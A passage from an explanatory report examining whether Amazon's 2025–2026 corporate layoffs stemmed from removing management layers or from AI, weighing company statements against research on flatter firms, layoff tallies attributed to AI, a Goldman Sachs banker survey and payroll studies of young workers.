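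The layoffs in the devices unit may reflect the end of a development cycle. Amazon had released new Kindles and tablets in the preceding weeks, and it introduced an alarm clock and a photo frame on the day of the layoffs. Finished products generally need fewer software developers than products still in development, which would fit Amazon's remark about its product plans. But a human resources vice president told staff that the decision followed a thorough review of the unit's structure, so the launches may have affected only the timing.

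Of these cuts, the October retail cut is the most likely to involve AI replacing workers. In January, Jassy had said he expected AI to reduce Amazon's need for people in work including customer service and coding. Nine months later, customer service and retail engineering lost jobs. Amazon had also built a customer service chatbot and AI tools for sellers. However, it is unclear from the team names which tasks the departing staff did or whether a tool had taken over those tasks.

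Amazon's public statements leave it unclear whether AI contributed to the December cut. In the remarks quoted in news reports, Glasser spoke of team structures and moving fast, and did not mention AI. EconoTimes noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cut. Grace L. wrote that the company insisted AI was not the reason, but she quoted no such denial. The denials by Nantel and Jassy in 2025 concerned the first large round, and do not apply to a decision made a year later, when AI tools were better.

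The Washington filing partly supports delayering as an explanation, because it included directors and senior managers. But engineers made up 28% of the 57 jobs, about the same share as in Washington's October 2025 notice, and most of the jobs cut in devices were in software development. Amazon's spokespeople also explained the later cuts in terms of priorities, product plans and efficiency, whereas Galetti had written of layers and bureaucracy when explaining the earlier ones. If Amazon was still mainly removing managers, its spokespeople had little reason to drop an explanation they had used for a year.

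### Claims about the results

Galetti wrote in October 2025 that Amazon's earlier changes had helped teams move faster. Outsiders have no good way to check this because Amazon does not publish how long its decisions take, how many approvals they need or how many levels separate Jassy from an engineer. Jassy's complaint about preparatory meetings in January 2026 suggests that he did not consider the problem solved.

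The Bedrock example in his April shareholder letter is more precise, but it is about what skilled engineers can do with AI tools. It doesn't show that removing managers helped them.

Amazon's financial results are hard to attribute to the restructuring. In the second quarter of 2026, sales rose by 20% and operating income by 43%, to $27.5 billion. Jassy highlighted AWS, which grew by almost 37%, its fastest rate in 18 quarters, according to Quasim. Demand for AI computing would have lifted profits even if Amazon had kept all its managers. Moving Prime Day into that quarter also raised sales.

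The ratio of managers to other staff would be the most direct test, since Jassy set a numerical target for it in 2024. Amazon's annual form for the US government offers a rough substitute, because it counts managers and professionals separately. The 2026 form would be the first to reflect both large rounds, but new warehouses could hide a fall in office managers because the form also counts shift managers.

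Amazon has also said it would keep hiring in strategic areas. Job advertisements could show which teams were recruiting, but not how many people they hired or whether those people replaced staff who had left. Amazon does not publish a count of corporate staff by division, which would show both.

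## What research says about flatter companies and layoffs blamed on AI

Amazon publishes too little about its managers and teams for outsiders to tell whether a flatter structure has made it faster or whether AI has taken over any of its office work. Researchers have studied both questions at other companies, though few are as large as Amazon.

### Flattening before AI

Large American companies were removing layers of management long before generative AI. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) followed about 300 of them from 1986 to 1999, using confidential pay data from the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*. They counted the managers who reported directly to each chief executive and the levels between the chief executive and the division heads, the lowest managers responsible for a unit's profits.

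The average number of direct reports rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels fell by more than a quarter. Division heads who moved closer to the top received higher pay and larger long-term incentives, so flattening did not simply save money. NBER's research summary, *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, also reports that pay differences between levels grew.

Competition was one reason companies became flatter. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf used the same kind of data and treated trade liberalisation as a natural experiment, because it exposed some companies to more new competition than others. They found that increased competition led companies to remove positions between the chief executive and division managers, and to have more managers report directly to the chief executive.

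This is the best research evidence for Galetti's October 2025 argument that Amazon had to be flatter because AI was speeding up its industry. But the data cover only the top of each hierarchy, and Jassy complained about meetings many levels below him.

Amazon could have met its 2024 target for managers and kept nearly all its layers, which may help explain why it might have gone further afterwards. In a perfectly even pyramid, the number of levels depends on how many people each manager supervises. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 105,770 managers in a corporate workforce of 350,000 implies about 3.3 direct reports each and roughly ten levels below the chief executive. Raising the ratio of other staff to managers by 15%, as Jassy ordered, would increase the average to about 3.7 direct reports and remove less than one level. Real hierarchies are uneven, so these figures are approximate.

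### Whether flatter companies decide faster

Jassy wanted the people doing the work to make more of the decisions, but Wulf's *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012) concluded that flattening can lead to more control and decision-making at the top. The paper combined data on corporate hierarchies with interviews with chief executives and evidence on how executives spend their time. A chief executive who removes the managers above division heads deals directly with more of those heads and can get involved in more of their decisions.

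In 2003 Rajan and Wulf interpreted flattening as a way of delegating authority, partly because companies were making more division heads corporate officers. The later article is more sceptical about the same trend. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but not who has the final say, so reporting lines and decision-making power can change in different directions. Amazon would have to change its approval rules as well as its chart to get what Jassy wanted.

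AI may further centralise decision-making in companies. Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* describes a theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim in which centralised companies are more likely to automate tasks in divisions that face uncertainty. This contradicts the common view that technology gives lower-level managers more authority, but it rests on assumptions about how companies behave rather than data from real companies.

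None of this research measured how long decisions took, so it is stronger evidence that competition leads companies to flatten than that flattening makes them faster.

Jassy's other stated aim was to run Amazon like the world's largest start-up. Lee (2022), in *The myth of the flat start-up*, studied young video game companies and distinguished creative success (novelty) from commercial success (profit). He found that a flatter hierarchy helped a company come up with original ideas but could lead to haphazard execution and commercial failure, because a few managers had too many people to direct.

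According to Fast Company Middle East, Lee studied the studios behind more than 190,000 games and found that each extra layer of management was associated with a drop of about 1% in average customer ratings. The difference is small and may not be caused by the extra layers, since studios that add them may also make different kinds of games. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that founders need to plan a hierarchy "way earlier than they think".

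His results apply only loosely to Amazon, because a studio hiring its first middle managers has little in common with a company removing one of perhaps ten levels. Lee said that flat structures tend to work best at smaller companies, according to Penn Today's *In business, 'flat' structures rarely work. Is there a solution?*. But the trade-off he described could exist between Amazon's teams. A group inventing a new device may benefit from fewer people to persuade, while a group that keeps the payment system running on Prime Day may need someone with time to coordinate the work.

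Zappos, an online shoe shop that Amazon owns, tried a far more radical change than Jassy has proposed. It adopted holacracy, which replaces ordinary managers with self-governing groups. John Bunch, who helped lead the change, recalled that business results became shaky and that the company's reputation for customer service was at risk, according to Fast Company Middle East. Jassy wants to keep managers but have fewer of them, each with more people.

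### How layoffs affect performance

Deepak Datta, James Guthrie and colleagues reviewed research on layoffs in *Causes and Effects of Employee Downsizing* (2010). They found that share prices generally fell when companies announced layoffs, while studies of later profits had mixed results.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between industries. *Dumb and Dumber* (2008), Guthrie and Datta's study of 122 companies, found that layoffs hurt profitability more in industries that were growing, spent heavily on research and used relatively little physical capital. Amazon is growing and spends heavily on research, but it uses more and more physical capital as it fills data centres with chips.

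In these studies, poor results after layoffs may have the same cause as the layoffs, because companies often cut jobs when they are already in trouble. Amazon, however, made its cuts while its sales and profits were rising. Many studies also count only cuts of at least 5% of a company's workforce. The 30,000 jobs were 7–9% of Amazon's corporate staff but less than 2% of all its employees, and cuts concentrated in offices may not have the same effects as closing a factory.

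The research is therefore a poor basis for predicting Amazon's profits and an even worse one for explaining why the company acted. Executives can sincerely believe that layoffs will make a company faster even if layoffs elsewhere have had disappointing results on average.

### The count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

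| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% |
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 7% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Revell (2026) reports in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that employers cited AI more often than any other reason for three months running in the spring of 2026. AI then almost disappeared from the count before returning in November. Improvements in AI tools cannot account for the 16-fold rise between October and November. The monthly figures depend heavily on whether a few large employers announce cuts and mention AI.

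Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, said in November that it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Such plans are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The tracker's total combines them with jobs already cut, so it doesn't distinguish between jobs AI has replaced and jobs employers expect it to replace.

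Employers may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, while attributions to AI rose, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Much of the fall came from the US government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, but the total fell by about a quarter even without government jobs. If AI had been adding layoffs on top of the usual ones, the total might have risen. But the total could also have fallen if AI caused more layoffs while other causes, such as shop closures, caused fewer.

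Amazon's layoffs show how much the totals for each reason depend on how Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies the cuts. The firm's *October Challenger Report* (2025) does not give the reason recorded for Amazon's 14,000 cuts. Challenger cannot have put them all under restructuring, because that category contained only 7,588 cuts nationwide that month. In January 2026, the AI category was too small to include all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts, and Challenger described Amazon as restructuring its layers of management. Unless Challenger divided one of the announcements among several reasons, it probably recorded the two rounds differently, although Galetti explained them in much the same terms.

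If the firm counted the October round under AI, Amazon alone accounted for 45% of the cuts attributed to AI that month and a quarter of those for all of 2025. In the first nine months of the year, employers nationwide had cited AI for only about 17,400 cuts.

In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said Amazon's January layoffs appeared "to be due more to over hiring and reducing layers" than to AI. He has watched layoffs for many years, but he was judging from outside the company and largely from what Amazon had said.

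An employer's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of its cause, even when the reason is easy to classify. Most layoffs have several causes, and the employer chooses which to mention without anyone checking. Announced cuts also do not always happen. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, said there was no sign in labour data that AI was replacing workers en masse.

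### What Goldman Sachs' bankers reported

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs surveyed more than 100 of its investment bankers about their corporate clients. The bankers reported that 11% of clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). Among technology, media and communications companies, the figure was 31%. Some 47% of the bankers said their clients mainly used AI to raise productivity and revenue, while about a fifth said it was mainly to reduce costs.

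The survey is a useful check on public statements because bankers hear things that companies leave out of press releases. But the bankers were describing other people's decisions, and they know their clients' executives better than they know the engineers. The survey also measures the number of companies rather than jobs, so a client that cut ten people because of AI counts the same as one that cut 10,000. Goldman's clients are not a random sample of American businesses, although ABC17 News reported the 11% as a share of US companies.

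The bankers expected many more cuts to come, predicting that clients would reduce headcount by 4% over the following year and 11% over three years. For technology companies, they predicted a 10% reduction over three years. Amazon cut 7–9% of its corporate jobs in three months, which is most of that reduction. However, the bankers were forecasting total headcount, and Amazon kept hiring in some areas.

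Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios in *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) that companies clearly leaned towards using AI for productivity and revenue. Higher productivity can still lead to job cuts, because a company whose staff get more done may sell more one year and employ fewer people the next.

### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll data record what employers did rather than what they said. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. Their main sample follows the same set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5–5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far AI language models could do or speed up their tasks, and tracked employment in each group after November 2022, when OpenAI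 released ChatGPT.

There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Total employment grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists report this as a 19% gap, because young people's employment in the exposed occupations ended at 89% of its starting level and would have reached 110% if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

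The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or growing in occupations where people mostly used AI to assist their work.

The main objection is that these are correlations. More and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists acknowledge all three problems but answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology companies.

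Another difficulty applies more directly to single employers. Earlier versions of the study mainly emphasized estimates that adjust for each company's overall changes in hiring, so that a company's shrinking for unrelated reasons is not mistaken for an effect of AI. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that these estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the analysis is set up.

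Amazon's layoffs look different from the pattern in the payroll data. Amazon dismissed people at many levels of seniority, including directors, whereas the young workers in the study mostly were never hired. If Amazon had responded to AI as the average employer in the sample appears to have done, it would have hired fewer graduates into jobs exposed to AI, without a sudden announcement. Amazon may also have hired fewer graduates, but it does not publish hiring figures by age or occupation.

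### Studies that update or dispute the payroll results

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used a monthly government survey of households to measure how much the mix of occupations across the workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their paper, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), compared this with the changes that followed the spread of personal computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had as the internet spread, by about one percentage point, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI was stable.

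This contradicts the idea of a sudden upheaval, but it does not strongly challenge the finding about young workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues point out that such household surveys are too small to track narrow groups precisely. A measure of the occupational mix can also miss layoffs, because the mix would not change if employers dismissed the same proportion of every occupation.

Evidence from 2026 mostly agrees with the earlier findings. Researchers can trace few layoffs to AI, but its effect on entry-level hiring is less certain. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject. Unemployment figures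 also leave out people who stop looking for work or settle for a worse job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker (2026), of the US Census Bureau, found patterns by age and industry in government records that broadly match the payroll results.

Studies that compare companies come closest to Amazon's case. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger counted a company as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies, again mainly because the adopters hired less. But companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest in other ways, which could explain part of the result.

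Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink have raised further problems with such comparisons, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Researchers cannot measure adoption well, and companies may change their staffing in anticipation of AI. The second problem matters most for Amazon, because a study that looks for job losses after a company adopts a tool will miss jobs cut earlier because executives expected the tool to work.

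CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, states that layoffs have been relatively more common at large companies that adopt AI, but it cites no study for this.

### Giving AI too much credit, or too little

Critics have accused companies of blaming AI for job cuts they made for other reasons, possibly to raise their share price. Challenger said of AI that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it", and Oxford Economics suspects the same.

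Journalists can attribute layoffs to AI even when the company does not. In his article on the Goldman survey, Quiroz-Gutierrez included Amazon's October round among the AI-related layoffs and described all 14,000 people as middle managers. But Washington state's notice listed mostly non-managers, and Jassy denied that the layoffs were linked to AI on the day the article came out.

Some people suspect the opposite, that companies play AI down to avoid blame from staff and politicians. In about the first year that New York's layoff form included a box for automation, none of more than 160 companies ticked it. Nationally, employers cited AI for around 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. At that rate, about eight of the New York companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is a share of jobs rather than companies, and some employers may have thought the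 question was optional. But it suggests that companies speak more freely about AI to investors than to state officials.

Companies can also respond to AI by leaving posts empty, which they don't have to explain publicly. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said he saw many companies "preemptively holding the line" on headcount in the hope of having smaller workforces, according to Fortune (2025). Challenger's count misses these companies because they have no layoffs to announce. If the payroll studies are right that AI affects jobs through hiring, the count could overstate AI's part in layoffs and still miss most of its effect on jobs.

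Better evidence on individual companies could separate the two charges.

| Evidence | If the company credits AI too much | If the company plays AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI before the cuts | Little use in the teams that lost jobs | Heavy use in those teams |
| Jobs abolished | Spread widely, or in weak businesses | Concentrated in tasks the tools perform |
| The work afterwards | Contractors or new hires do it, or it stops | Fewer people complete it to the same standard |
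| Planning documents | Savings targets set without reference to AI | Estimates of the work AI will take over |

The planning documents would be the most valuable evidence if they date from before the announcement. Managers wrote them while choosing which jobs to cut, so they are harder to change afterward than the company's explanation. They are also the only evidence in the table that could show whether the company expected AI to replace the workers.

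The first charge does not fit Amazon very well, because Jassy and Nantel denied that AI was the main cause. The second charge is possible, given Jassy's June 2025 forecast, but nobody has yet produced a planning document that would prove it.

### What national figures can say about one company

National employment data cannot show whether Amazon cut jobs because of AI. The 30,000 jobs amount to less than 0.02% of the US labour force, and some of them were abroad, so the cuts would be too small to see in national figures even if AI were the reason for all of them. Amazon could also have had other reasons for its cuts, even if many other companies were cutting jobs because of AI.

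The studies also measure effects, so they cannot resolve the dispute over whether Amazon's executives cut jobs because they expected too much of AI.

The research can change how much evidence a claim about Amazon needs. In the Goldman survey, nearly a third of technology clients were reportedly cutting jobs because of AI, which makes such a motive fairly ordinary for a technology company, though most were not. Jassy's denial should lower the estimated probability that AI motivated Amazon's cuts, by an amount that depends on how often companies with an AI motive deny it. If, for illustration, half of them do, and every company without such a motive also denies it, a starting probability of 31% would fall to 18%. If companies with an AI motive nearly always denied it, the denial would hardly change the estimate.

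The payroll studies find no sign that AI has replaced large numbers of experienced workers elsewhere, which makes it less likely that it had already replaced many experienced office workers at Amazon by October 2025. Amazon builds its own AI tools and could have been ahead of other employers, but its engineers would then probably have described tools that did their colleagues' jobs, and most of those who spoke to reporters described the opposite. The studies are much weaker evidence against the possibility that Amazon cut jobs because it expected AI to replace workers later.

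The economists look for job losses in occupations whose tasks AI can perform. Cuts made to pay for data centres may fall in other occupations, so this research does not test whether companies are laying people off to finance AI.
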